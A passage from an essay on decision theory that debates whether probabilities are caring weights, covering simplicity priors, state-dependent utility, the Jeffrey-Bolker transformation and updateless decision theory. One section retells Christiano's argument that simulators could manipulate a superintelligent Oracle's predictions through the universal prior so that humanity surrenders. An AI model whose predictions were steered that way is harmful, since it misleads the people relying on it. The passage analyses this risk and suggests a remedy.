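The commenter kokotajlod gave a better version of the objection under Benya's post. Suppose you believe that the universe is so large that everything physically possible happens somewhere, and that a teapot orbits the sun between Mars and Jupiter. Nobody has seen the teapot, but you can say that you care most about the copies of you whose solar systems contain one. Your bets on the teapot then make sense, and the same reasoning would justify bets on almost anything else. Kokotajlod asked whether this differed in principle from Garrabrant's proposal.

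Garrabrant said there was no objective reason to care more about simpler worlds. He compared this to morality. He thinks killing is bad, and it wouldn't stop being bad if he changed his mind. In the same way, simple worlds are more important from his point of view, whatever others think.

Kokotajlod replied that this counts against the theory. Suppose two camps of physicists use different measures of simplicity and therefore bet differently on what a new collider will show. When the result comes in, the losing camp can say that they live in one of the more complicated worlds and that they never made a prediction, so the experiment wouldn't settle anything between the two camps.

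He also suspected that Garrabrant only wished he valued simplicity. If someone proved there is an objective measure that favours simple worlds, Garrabrant would presumably be relieved and go back to valuing all worlds equally. Garrabrant answered that each world has one weight, which can be subjective or objective. If he learned of an objective measure, it would replace his own, so he wouldn't count simplicity twice.

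This answer is consistent, but kokotajlod seems right about the evidence. Someone who adopts premise 4 to get ordinary behaviour can't then count that behaviour in the theory's favour. Garrabrant needs people to find the preference for simplicity plausible in its own right, and several of his readers didn't.

### Evolution and the taste for simplicity

Other readers asked where such a preference could come from. An engineer could build an agent with any caring measure, so minds don't have to care more about simpler worlds. One reader asked which of our ancestors already had the measure if evolution gave it to us: monkeys, fish or bacteria.

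Garrabrant replied that evolution produces minds that think in terms of simplicity in the worlds where this works. In a sense even bacteria do this, because they depend on chemistry staying the same. The reader objected that evolution adapts creatures to the environment they actually live in, so it should give them something like a prior already updated on that environment. On this view, a creature that started again from a prior over all possible worlds would be wasting effort.

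Garrabrant answered that an agent's actions don't change the worlds that don't contain her, so her preferences about those worlds don't affect how she behaves or how many offspring she has. This explains why evolution wouldn't remove such preferences, but not why anyone has them.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on Benya's post, gave a more detailed account, in which evolution killed off creatures that expected a thing to happen because it had never happened before. The survivors expect familiar regularities to continue. Nesov noticed that he relied on the same tendency when he preferred this explanation to one in which magic selected our minds in a weird world.

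His account explains a good deal about how people learn, but it doesn't favour world A over world B. The two worlds are identical up to day 10, so the same creatures have died out through natural selection in both. The account also seems to describe what people expect, which is not obviously what they care about. One reader accepted that people have evolved to like simple theories, but said it makes little sense to care less about people because they "run on uglier physics".

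### Obelisks and inscriptions

People can also exploit an exact formula for the weights. *PSA*, a later post about this debate, lists as a drawback that simplicity priors seem to make people matter more the easier they are to find. David Matolcsi has developed this complaint into two examples, which he discusses in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026).

In the first example, an agent needs to weight the moments within a world as well as the world itself. If a world with an n-bit description can contain 4ⁿ planets, halving a world's weight for each bit of its description doesn't keep the weighted number of planets finite. The usual solution, as in UDASSA, is to weight moments by simplicity too.

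Suppose a universe contains about 10¹⁸ civilisations, so that it normally takes 60 bits to pick one out. "The civilisation with the biggest golden obelisk" might take only 30. A party around that obelisk would then count about a billion (2³⁰) times as much as an equally good party elsewhere. Every civilisation would have a reason to build a bigger obelisk than its rivals, until they had all spent their resources on obelisks. Matolcsi finds it absurd that anyone could make their lives more real in this way. He says the obelisk is a joke, and that a real race would more likely be over some huge computation that is easy to describe.

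He had come across the idea before. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, he quotes a friend who said that our souls surely benefited when humanity created the hottest object in the known universe. A reader pointed out that cosmic rays reach far higher energies than any collider, so humanity doesn't hold the record.

In the second example, people live in a world with simple laws but limited resources, so nobody can live forever. Their mathematicians write a program for a better world with unlimited time and include scans of their own brains. They can't run the program, and the scans make it so long that the better world has practically no weight. So they print the program and spread copies of it across the galaxies. The better world can now be specified much more briefly by taking the laws of the first world, finding the most common text in it, and running that text as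 a program. If this adds 30 bits to the description of the first world, the better world has about a billionth of the first one's weight. Without the copies, scans that take 10¹⁶ bits would have given it a weight of around 2 to the power of −10¹⁶.

Garrabrant's dialogue doesn't mention weights within worlds, so he could perhaps avoid the problem of the obelisk. The inscriptions are harder for him to avoid, because they exploit the weights of whole worlds.

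The inhabitants of the first world have the same reason to write the text even if that world's laws always implied that they would. A defender might say that the better world therefore always had a short description and the inscriptions change nothing, as one reader argued about the hottest object. But the inhabitants still decide whether to write the text, and if they decide not to, the short description doesn't exist.

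Another reader suggested a prior that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed, which penalises long computations as well as long programs. Matolcsi doubts that it helps, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time. Aliens who lived 6 billion years after the Big Bang would have an advantage of about one bit over us, which we could easily offset by building a bigger obelisk.

Matolcsi's own solution is to add a "no shenanigans" clause. He can do this because he is choosing what to care about, whereas someone who believes in a reality measure has to accept whatever it implies. He sees no obligation to make his moral theories mathematically elegant.

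### Simulators who influence predictions

People in other worlds might also exploit a simplicity prior. The argument comes from Paul Christiano, and Matolcsi retells it as a story about an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity has to choose between fighting its alien neighbours and giving in to their demands. It asks the Oracle how likely the President is to look back in ten years and approve of each choice.

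By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and the President would be pleased. But the Oracle considers that it may be simulated. Simulating an Oracle at the moment of an important prediction takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one. The simulators would have a motive, since controlling what most Oracles see would let them influence real decisions in other universes. The Oracle also works out that the aliens' values are more common than human values among possible simulators. It concludes that most Oracles in its position will see an approving President if they recommend giving in, and a disapproving one if they recommend war. So it predicts that giving in will turn out better, and humanity hands over its planets.

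An Oracle with a universal prior needs only one simulation, not millions, if the simulators live in a world with very simple laws and run the simulation somewhere easy to describe.

According to Matolcsi, humanity's mistake was to ask for a probability instead of an expected value. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for every real one, but the real one affects 10¹² times as much as any simulated one. The Oracle is almost certainly in a simulation, but 99.9999 percent of what is at stake depends on the real decision. An agent who weighs decisions by their importance will therefore choose what is best in the real case. If the simulators offer something valuable outside the simulation, Matolcsi considers that a fair deal, which the agent may reasonably accept.

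Matolcsi admits that much of the story is speculative and that it probably doesn't matter in practice for now. One commenter argued that nobody could work out what simulators want, because almost any set of values would give them a reason to run simulations. Matolcsi expects a superintelligent machine to learn at least something about the distribution of their values, which is enough for his argument. Another commenter thought that people's intuitive estimates of description length are too unreliable for the argument to work.

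### Matolcsi's alternative

Matolcsi agrees with Garrabrant that there is no reality measure. He argues that if one side of a room were less real than the other, nobody who walked across it would notice, so we could never find out how reality was distributed. But he doesn't feel that simplicity deserves a special place among the things he cares about. He calls his proposal *Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care*, or OSAC.

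An agent who follows OSAC chooses a weight for each of many distributions over worlds and moments. One distribution might cover all of space and time, with moments counting 1 percent less for every billion years since the Big Bang. If that distribution has a weight of 2 percent, filling the whole universe with joy would achieve 2 percent of everything she wants. An action that raises the share filled with joy, as measured by that distribution, from 0.002 to 0.003 adds 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002 to her total.

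The value of each distribution has an upper limit. If she learns that there are a hundred times as many stars as she thought, the distribution is still worth at most 2 percent. If she learns that she can't affect any noticeable part of it, she has to look for value in the other distributions. The limit also prevents a distribution with a tiny weight from dominating her decisions when somebody claims that infinite rewards are at stake. Matolcsi estimates that about 1 in 10,000 of his influence on what he values depends on some existing religion being true, and promises of an infinite heaven can't increase that share.

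He gives about 0.1 percent of his care to distributions based on mathematical simplicity. The rest goes to distributions based on all sorts of human ideas, which he calls *mystical*. One gives the most weight to the most dramatic worlds, another to the best worlds, and another to the worst, which he would like to make a little less bad.

To show why he starts so broadly, Matolcsi imagines a voice from a burning bush. It says that this is the most just and merciful of worlds, full of spirits and miracles, and convincingly explains why there is evil. It would be strange to walk away because you had already decided to care only about mathematically simple worlds. Matolcsi thinks that people who start with a simplicity prior are cheating, because they find it appealing only after seeing how well simple physics works. He would rather start with everything that sounds appealing and let his observations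 narrow that down.

He argues that he should still act mostly for the simple worlds, even though 99.9 percent of his care is for other worlds, because the simple ones are those he can influence. The most dramatic worlds probably contain dragons, and the people who can do the most good there are the ones who see dragons. An agent who sees every object fall with the same acceleration is in a poor position to help. She could affect the dramatic worlds only in some roundabout way, for example if a god in a dramatic world creates orderly worlds and rescues the people who behave well in them.

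Matolcsi puts numbers on this. He gives such stories the same 0.1 percent that he gives to simplicity, and then divides by four because they are unnatural. The part of his care that he can affect through the mystical distributions is therefore

$$99.9\% \times 0.1\% \times \tfrac14 \approx 0.025\%$$

He can directly affect the whole 0.1 percent that goes to simple worlds, so mystical worlds account for 0.025/(0.1 + 0.025), or about 20 percent, of his influence. He halves this to 10 percent because he seems to live at an especially important time, which gives him unusual influence in the simple worlds but not clearly in the mystical ones. He then lowers it to 1 percent because he has so little idea of what would help in a world run by an inscrutable god.

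Matolcsi calls all these numbers "kind of made up". The first hardly affects the result, because he uses it for both simplicity and the roundabout stories. If he raised it from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, the mystical share would fall only from 20 percent to 18 percent. But if he gave the roundabout stories 1 percent and kept simplicity at 0.1 percent, the mystical share would start at 71 percent. A reader asked why the two numbers should be related at all. Matolcsi answered that both depend on how odd it is to place a special value on simple physics, whether he does it or a god in some other world does.

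The remaining 1 percent makes little difference to what he does. The best he can do for the mystical worlds is become wiser and more virtuous, so that someone could trust him with power in a world he doesn't understand. He suggests he should perhaps call his grandparents a bit more often than he would if he cared only about the simple worlds.

He expects to settle the exact weights only after long reflection, and he worries that until then he can adjust them in each puzzle to get the answer he wants. He would like to see whether two people who start from OSAC reach similar conclusions about puzzles he hasn't discussed. One reader expected them to diverge a good deal even if the framework worked as intended, because their philosophical intuitions would differ.

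## Whether choices can tell probability from caring

The choices of an agent who maximises expected utility depend only on the product of each world's weight and the utility of what happens there. If we raise a world's weight and lower its utilities in proportion, her choices stay the same, so it is hard to see how anyone could tell from them whether she thinks a world unlikely or cares little about it.

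### Two agents who always agree

Ada gives a weight of 0.5 to world A, where the sun always rises, and 0.5 to world B, where it stops on day 11. Ben gives them 0.8 and 0.2. But everything that happens in A matters only 0.625 times as much to Ben as it does to Ada, and everything in B matters 2.5 times as much. If an act has utility x for Ada in A and y in B, Ben values it at

$$0.8 \times 0.625\,x + 0.2 \times 2.5\,y = 0.5\,x + 0.5\,y$$

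which is Ada's value too. For example, a bet that gains her 4 in A and loses her 3 in B is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. For Ben, the gain is 2.5 and the loss is 7.5, so the bet is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 as well. The two of them will rank all acts in the same order.

We can replace any weights p with any other weights q in the same way, by multiplying the utilities in each world w by p(w)/q(w). This fails only if one set of weights gives zero to a world and the other doesn't. Choices can therefore show that an agent ignores a world, but not whether she ignores it because she thinks it impossible or because she doesn't care about it.

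The agent who refused the bet on day 11 because A counted nine times as much as B could be 90 percent sure of A and care about both equally, or she could think both equally likely and care nine times as much about A. She could also be 99 percent sure of A and care eleven times as much about B, since 0.99 × 1 is nine times 0.01 × 11.

### A prize worth the same in every world

Savage's theorem, which Greaves used to get exact weights for branches, doesn't rule this out. By the theorem, exactly one probability measure fits an agent's preferences if each prize must have the same utility in every state. A prize that is worth 1 to Ada in both worlds is worth 0.625 to Ben in A and 2.5 in B, so this condition excludes Ben's own weights and utilities. Anyone who applies the theorem to Ben's choices will conclude that his probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5.

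One of Savage's axioms requires an agent to rank prizes in the same order in every state. This excludes someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses if it rains and sunglasses to an umbrella if it doesn't, and one might expect the axioms to exclude people like Ben too. Another axiom concerns the test for which of two events is more probable. The tester offers a better prize on one event and a worse prize on the other, and then the reverse. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that Savage requires the test to give the same answer whichever two prizes the tester uses.

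Ben satisfies both requirements because he multiplies all utilities within a world by the same number, which changes neither the order of the prizes nor the result of any test. An agent who ranks prizes differently in different worlds violates the axioms, but an agent who cares more about everything in one world than in another does not.

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane did much of the classic work on it, including *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). Savage's probability is unique only given the convention that a prize has the same value in every state, and we can't tell from the agent's choices whether this is true of her.

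Others have tried to do without the convention. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler give axioms within Savage's framework for agents whose utilities depend on events. The resulting probabilities aren't unique, so Karni and Schmeidler offer a separate economic reason for selecting one. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two systems from the early 1980s. One requires the theorist to choose an arbitrary auxiliary probability, so it doesn't guarantee a unique result. The other guarantees a unique result, but its probabilities can differ from those given by Anscombe and Aumann's theorem, even for an agent whose preferences look state-independent. A method can therefore produce a single probability without showing that it is the agent's own.

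### Dollars, chocolate and planets

An obvious response is to look for a prize whose value is constant. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi tries to define a probability as the odds at which he would be indifferent between the two sides of a bet, and he tests several prizes.

Choices between money prizes don't reliably show how likely someone thinks hyperinflation is. To find out whether a person puts the probability of hyperinflation in the next ten years above 1/11, one might offer them a choice between $1 if it doesn't happen and $10 if it does. But ten dollars won't buy much during hyperinflation, so they might choose the $1 even if they thought hyperinflation quite likely.

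This effect can be large. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance of hyperinflation, which would make a dollar worth a fiftieth of what it is worth now. You would be indifferent between getting $1 if there is no hyperinflation and getting $450 if there is. Someone who assumed that dollars have a constant value would infer that you assign hyperinflation a probability of 1/451, or about 0.2 percent. Now suppose the prizes are tins of food, each of which would be worth twice as much to you after hyperinflation. You would be indifferent between one tin without hyperinflation and 4.5 tins with it, and someone who assumed that tins have a constant value would infer a probability of about 18 percent.

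Finance routinely uses this kind of exchange. Traders price derivatives with a *risk-neutral measure*, which gives extra weight to outcomes in which investors value money more, and then treat a dollar as equally valuable in every outcome. A reader of Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* points out that the measure is mathematically a probability and feels like one to the people who use it every day.

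Matolcsi next makes the prize an experience, eating chocolate, and applies this to the Sleeping Beauty problem, of which Price's example was a variant. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads, and twice if it lands tails, wiping her memory in between. The question is how probable she should think heads is when she wakes.

If Sleeping Beauty bets money at each waking, she should bet as if the probability of heads were 1/3. Suppose that at each waking she wins $2 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. Heads brings her $2 once, while tails costs her $1 twice, so she breaks even on average.

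With chocolate, she chooses at each waking between a piece if the coin landed heads and a piece if a random number generator produces a number below p. Her probability of heads is the p that makes her indifferent. It depends on how much she values eating a second, identical piece after she has forgotten the first. Let the first piece be worth 1 and the second s, where s is between 0 and 1. Betting on heads is worth 1/2. If she uses the generator, she gets a piece with probability p after heads, and after tails she has two chances, so the generator is worth

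$$\tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\left[\,2p(1-p) + p^2(1+s)\,\right]$$

Setting this equal to 1/2 gives 3p − (1 − s)p² = 1. If the second piece is worth as much as the first, p is 1/3. If it is worth half as much, p is about 0.354, and if it adds nothing, p is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. Matolcsi's intuition is that two forgotten pieces are somewhat better than one, though not twice as good, so his answer is between 0.333 and 0.382. He finds it unnatural that the probability of heads should depend on his views about repeated experiences.

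He then considers perhaps the cleanest prize, a new happy planet far away and unaffected by anything on Earth. If he doesn't mind whether the planet appears when hyperinflation happens or when the generator produces a number below 0.10, he gives hyperinflation a probability of 10 percent. With this prize, it seems to him that Beauty's answer returns to 1/3. But when he asks whether he is in a simulation, he doesn't know whether the planet would appear inside or outside it. And when he asks how many alien civilisations exist, an extra planet may be worth less if there are already a great many.

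The planet solves the hyperinflation problem because its value doesn't depend on prices. It can't separate belief from caring, though, because an agent who cares less about a world also cares less about a planet in it. Suppose Ben can choose between getting a planet if he is in world B and getting one if the generator produces a number below p. He is only 20 percent sure of B, but he will be indifferent when p is 0.5, just like Ada. Any prize located in the worlds has this problem, because how much an agent cares about a world affects how much they value everything in it.

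Matolcsi keeps probabilities for ordinary questions, where he assumes that he lives in a materialistic world and not in a simulation. For stranger questions, he asks which action the answer would affect. He doesn't see what a probability adds to a description of an agent's bets. Even surprise seems to him like losing a bet, because he spent time planning for something that didn't happen. One reader replied that winning hypothetical bets is a different concept from measuring how likely something is, even if one can use bets to find out about likelihood.

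### Probabilities without prizes

Perhaps Savage's theory creates the difficulty by separating prizes from states. Broome discusses one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer may get a cramp and drown, so how much she values the swim depends on how likely she thinks that is. It is hard to find a prize whose value doesn't depend on any beliefs.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that doesn't need such prizes. Its agent ranks *propositions*, such as "I go for a swim", roughly by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. Every proposition has both a probability P and a utility U. If X and Y can't both be true, then

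$$U(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,U(X) + P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

The agent never has to imagine gambles that conflict with what she knows about causes, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, states conditions under which probabilities and utilities can represent such a ranking, and how far the ranking determines them.

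It doesn't determine them completely. If P and U fit the agent's preferences, so do

$$P' = P\,(cU + d), \qquad U' = \frac{aU + b}{cU + d}$$

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. First, ad − bc is positive, which makes U′ rise whenever U does and so preserves the ranking. Second, cU + d is 1 for the proposition that is true in every world, so that the new probabilities still sum to 1. Third, cU + d is positive for every proposition the agent ranks, because probabilities can't be negative. The averaging formula still holds because P′ and the product P′U′ both add up over incompatible propositions, just as P and PU do.

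This is the *Jeffrey-Bolker transformation*. Demski draws each proposition as an arrow, with its probability as the horizontal coordinate and its probability times its utility as the vertical one. The arrow's slope is the proposition's utility. Rotating all the arrows together changes the probabilities and utilities but not the order of preference. He credits the arrows to Garrabrant, who built on an observation by Nesov.

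In Demski's example, you can take the left path or the right path, and you are equally likely to be in Left World or Right World. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. You don't yet know which path you will take, so each of the four combinations of world and path starts with a probability of 1/4. The table applies the transformation with a = 1, b = 0, c = −1/2 and d = 1.

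| Result | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden city (Left World, left path) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Village (Right World, right path) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |
| Swamp (Right World, left path) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Bandits (Left World, right path) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |

Going left has a utility of 0.25 with the original numbers and about 0.29 with the new ones, while going right has −0.25 and about −0.22. You go left in both cases, but with the new numbers your choice is now evidence about which world you are in. The probability of Left World is 29 percent if you go left and 67 percent if you go right.

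One reader asked how your choice could be correlated with a hidden fact about the world. Demski replied that this is a counterintuitive consequence of the theory, and that he considers axioms like Savage's, which exclude it, to be cheating. You could reject the new numbers if you were sure that your choice isn't correlated with which world you are in, but you would be relying on a belief that your ranking of propositions doesn't reveal.

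### What the transformation leaves fixed

The transformation preserves the agent's preference order and the probability of any proposition the agent values the same as the proposition that is true in every world. In the example, learning that you are in Left World is neither good nor bad news on average, so the probability of being there stays at 0.5. All other probabilities can change, and so can their order. Meeting the bandits starts out as probable as finding the golden city and ends up three times as probable. Steele and Stefánsson (2025), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that Jeffrey's theory doesn't determine which of two propositions the agent thinks is more probable.

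Preferences do fix every probability if some propositions have arbitrarily high utilities and others have arbitrarily low ones. In that case, cU + d can stay positive only if c is zero, so d must be 1 and P′ is the same as P. But this requires extreme preferences, and Broome remarks that nobody has given an intuitive account of what makes preferences unbounded in both directions.

Demski says that the transformation makes it somewhat more natural to think of probabilities as a caring measure. The transformation supports that view less than the comparison between Ada and Ben does, because its changes always depend on utility. It raises the probability of better propositions when c is positive and of worse ones when c is negative. It can't move weight towards simpler worlds just because they are simpler, so it can't turn a neutral agent into one with Garrabrant's preference for simplicity.

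Jeffrey's theory can distinguish Ada from Ben. Ada would rather learn that she is in world A, with a result worth 4 to her, than that she is in world B, with a result worth 3 to her. Ben would prefer the news that he is in world B, because he gives the same two results utilities of 2.5 and 7.5. Their choices among acts never show this difference, because no act determines which world they are in. The comparison also assumes that only one of the worlds is actual, or that the agent is in only one of them. Someone who thinks that both exist and that her decision affects both has no such news to hope for, so Jeffrey's test can't be neutral between her and someone who believes in probabilities.

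### Evidence, learning and introspection

Beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence and caring isn't, but watching how Ada's and Ben's choices change when they learn something still doesn't reveal their priors. Suppose they make an observation that is twice as likely in A as in B. Ada's weights change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 2/3 and 1/3, and Ben's from 0.8 and 0.2 to 8/9 and 1/9. After Ben multiplies by his utilities, A counts twice as much as B for him, as it does for Ada, so they still make the same choices. The change in their choices shows only that both accept a likelihood ratio of two to one.

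If learning can change an agent's values, an observer can't assume that every change after an experience is a change of belief. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend Jeffrey's theory to agents who refine both their values and their beliefs. Also, since a prior comes before any learning, even a perfect record of what the agent later learned would leave open how to interpret the prior.

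Introspection tells probability from caring better than choices do. Someone who refuses to bet on a horse usually knows whether she thinks it will lose or dislikes gambling. Steele and Stefánsson (2015), in an earlier edition of *Notes to Decision Theory*, note that an agent has evidence an observer lacks about how she sees a decision, including evidence from introspection. This is a good reason to think that belief and value are distinct in ordinary cases. Introspection is less helpful with whole possible worlds, where Dai has suggested that expecting a simple world may be what caring more about simple worlds feels like. It also seems too imprecise to tell a weight of 0.50 from one of 0.51.

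How much this matters depends on what preferences are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers treat them as judgments that explain an agent's choices, while *revealed preference theory*, popular among economists, treats them as only patterns of choice. If preferences are only patterns of choice, Ada and Ben have the same preferences, and there may be no further fact about what each of them believes, whereas most philosophers' view allows that the two can think differently even if they always act the same way.

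Someone who accepts only patterns of choice also has to treat the formula for expected utility as a convention. *Realism and representations in decision theory* considers replacing each probability p with another number, such as b = 9p + 1. If the agent then multiplies each utility by b − 1, she gets nine times the usual expected utility and makes the same choices. Nobody would conclude that she is nine times as confident as we thought. The existence of an alternative description doesn't show that it is correct, and this includes the description of her probabilities as measures of caring. Her choices are equally compatible with her having ordinary beliefs.

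The caring reading also needs a convention for which good to use when comparing how much an agent cares about different worlds. Suppose an agent values a happy planet equally in worlds A and B, but values a piece of chocolate at a thousandth of a planet in A and two thousandths in B. If we measure her caring in planets, the worlds get 1/2 each, but if we measure it in chocolate, A gets 1/3 and B gets 2/3. Savage's axioms exclude this agent because the two prizes imply different odds.

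This makes it hard to show from behaviour that each agent has a determinate prior. Even a complete record of perfectly coherent choices among acts gives exact weights only after we decide how to compare utilities across worlds. Coherence arguments for a single prior have the same limit if they start from an agent's bets, because bets constrain only the products of weight and utility.

The fact that both descriptions fit the agent doesn't show that her prior is indeterminate. The same act is best under Ada's description and Ben's in every case, so she never has to choose between them. If she instead kept Ada's utilities and couldn't settle between weights of 0.5 and 0.8 for world A, the best act would sometimes depend on which weight she used. A bet that gains 1 in A and loses 2 in B is worth −0.5 with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.4 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

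## What evidence does to a caring measure

Someone who has seen ten sunrises normally stops worrying about a world where the sun rises only three times. If the weight she gives that world is a belief, Bayes' rule explains why, since the evidence has ruled the world out. Her loss of concern is harder to explain if the weight measures how much she cares about what happens there, because ten sunrises in her own world don't seem to be a reason to care less about people in a world where the sun has stopped rising.

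Wei Dai answers that the weights never change. An agent can keep the same caring measure all her life and still act as if she were learning from experience.

### Choosing a policy in advance

A *policy* specifies an act for every observation the agent might make. In *updateless choice*, she scores each policy by its effects in all possible worlds, including those her observations rule out, and weights each world by her original prior. She adopts the policy with the highest total and does what it prescribes for the observation she actually makes.

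Dai proposed this idea, later named *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives all the AI's memories and sensory data as one string of bits and returns another string. Possible worlds are programs, and some of them call the algorithm as a subroutine, so its output for a given input affects every program that calls it with that input. The algorithm has preferences about how these programs run. If its preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others, a weight for each program and a utility function can represent them.

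Dai's first version picks an output only for the input that has arrived. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a later version that compares complete policies before looking at the input. This could matter if, for example, two copies of an agent sit in rooms 1 and 2 and win a prize only if they press different buttons. Neither copy can work out which button to press by considering its own room alone, but the policy "left in room 1, right in room 2" always wins.

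### Why this usually agrees with Bayes' rule

Suppose the agent makes one observation and then acts. Let p(w) be her weight for world w, o(w) what she observes there, and π(o) the act that policy π prescribes after observation o. Assume that her act after observing o affects only worlds in which she observes o. Her utility in w then depends only on w and on π(o(w)), and we can group the worlds by what she observes in them:

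$$V(\pi) = \sum_w p(w)\,u(w, \pi(o(w))) = \sum_o \;\sum_{w\,:\,o(w)=o} p(w)\,u(w, \pi(o))$$

Each group depends on only one of the policy's instructions, so she can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each group separately. After observing o, the best policy prescribes the act a that maximises

$$\sum_{w\,:\,o(w)=o} p(w)\,u(w,a)$$

A Bayesian who observes o gives zero weight to every world outside this group and divides the remaining weights by their total, P(o). She then maximises

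$$\sum_{w\,:\,o(w)=o} \frac{p(w)}{P(o)}\,u(w,a)$$

P(o) is positive and the same for every act, so dividing by it can't change which act is best. The two agents therefore make the same choices. If what the agent sees depends partly on chance within a world, the same proof works with p(w) multiplied by the likelihood of o in w.

The bet on day 11 gains 1 unit if the sun rises and loses 20 if it doesn't. An agent that keeps its prior weights of 0.45 for world A, where the sun rises, and 0.05 for world B, where it doesn't, values a policy of accepting after ten sunrises at 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.55. A Bayesian divides this by 0.5, the combined weight of the two worlds, and gets −1.1, so both agents refuse. The first agent also keeps the original weight on the world with only three sunrises, but the policy doesn't affect that world because nobody there ever sees ten.

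On this account, the agent learns from evidence which worlds she can affect, but the evidence does not change how much she cares about each one. Matolcsi reasons similarly when he acts mostly for simple worlds because those are the ones he can influence.

Dai gives the example of an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability of red, and her score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that comes out. If she always says one half, her total after ten draws is −10. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. There are 252 equally likely orders of colours, and this policy gives each a probability of 1/252, so it always scores about −7.98. An agent who follows it seems to learn from every draw, although she can choose the whole policy before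 the first one.

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai describes ordinary Bayesian updating as an approximation to UDT that works in most situations.

### Counterfactual mugging

The approximation fails when what happens in one world depends on what the agent would do in another. The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a completely honest being who can predict your decisions, has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You hadn't heard of this game before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

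Let w be your prior weight on heads, and treat dollars as utility. A policy of refusing is worth 0, and a policy of paying is worth

$$10{,}000\,w - 100\,(1-w)$$

Paying is worth 10,100w − 100 dollars, so it is best when w exceeds 1/101. For a fair coin, it is worth $4,950.

Seeing tails doesn't change this calculation, because an updateless agent keeps using the original w. A Bayesian who has updated gives heads a probability of zero, so she sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. The proof above doesn't apply here, because what you do after seeing tails affects the heads world through Omega's prediction.

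Paying can be the best policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. If Omega is right with probability r whatever your policy is, a policy of paying raises your chance of getting the $10,000 on heads from 1 − r to r. With a fair coin, paying is best if 10,000(2r − 1) exceeds 100, so Omega only needs to be right more than 50.5 percent of the time.

Nesov grants that paying looks absurd once the coin has landed. He also stipulates that if quantum mechanics creates many branches, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, so you can't justify paying by supposing that many of your other selves collect the money. Paying seems less absurd on the caring reading, because if the possible world where the coin landed heads is as real as this one, you are giving up $100 so that someone you care about equally gets $10,000.

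People who think only one world is real can defend paying on grounds of consistency. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that the two most common decision theories refuse to pay when Omega asks, but would have recommended agreeing to the deal before the toss. (*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it causes, and *evidential decision theory*, or EDT, by what it is evidence for.) If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract fining you $1,000 for refusing. An updateless agent behaves as if she had signed it. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating this as cooperation with your past self, separate from the question of which decision theory is correct.

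A reader of Nesov's post offered a more ordinary case. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You aren't home, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. The reader asked whether you owe him $100. Another reader said yes, while a third objected that you have a friendship to protect with Bob but not with Omega.

The caring reading doesn't by itself require you to pay. You might care about both outcomes before the toss, but afterwards care only about people in the world you turn out to be in. Philosophers call values *indexical* if they refer to the agent's own position. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai says indexical values aren't reflectively consistent, meaning an agent who has them would want to change them. Before the toss, you would want to stop your later self from refusing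 to pay. Dai adds that UDT deals with this problem only by assuming the agent has no such values. So the claim that observation never changes the weights is an assumption about what the agent cares about.

### Two ways the prior can go on mattering

Two agents can make all the same predictions and still choose differently. This is an objection to defenders of the universal prior, who say that its starting weights matter less and less because its predictions converge on any computable source.

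This happens when an updateless agent's choice depends on a world she has ruled out. Suppose the sun rises on day 11 and Omega then asks her for 1 unit of utility. If the sun hadn't risen, Omega would have given her 100 units, provided it predicted that she would pay if the sun rose. An agent with weights of 0.45 for A and 0.05 for B pays, because 0.05 × 100 − 0.45 × 1 = 4.55. A second agent's universal machine needs ten more bits to describe B than A, so he gives B 1/1,024 of A's weight. In units of A's weight, paying is worth 100/1,024 − 1 ≈ −0.90 to him, so he refuses.

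Both agents have ruled out B, and they may agree about everything they will observe from now on. They would still give Omega different answers, even if it asked a thousand years from now. People can usually agree on the weights for a coin, but here the weights come from the choice of universal machine, and no later evidence makes that choice irrelevant.

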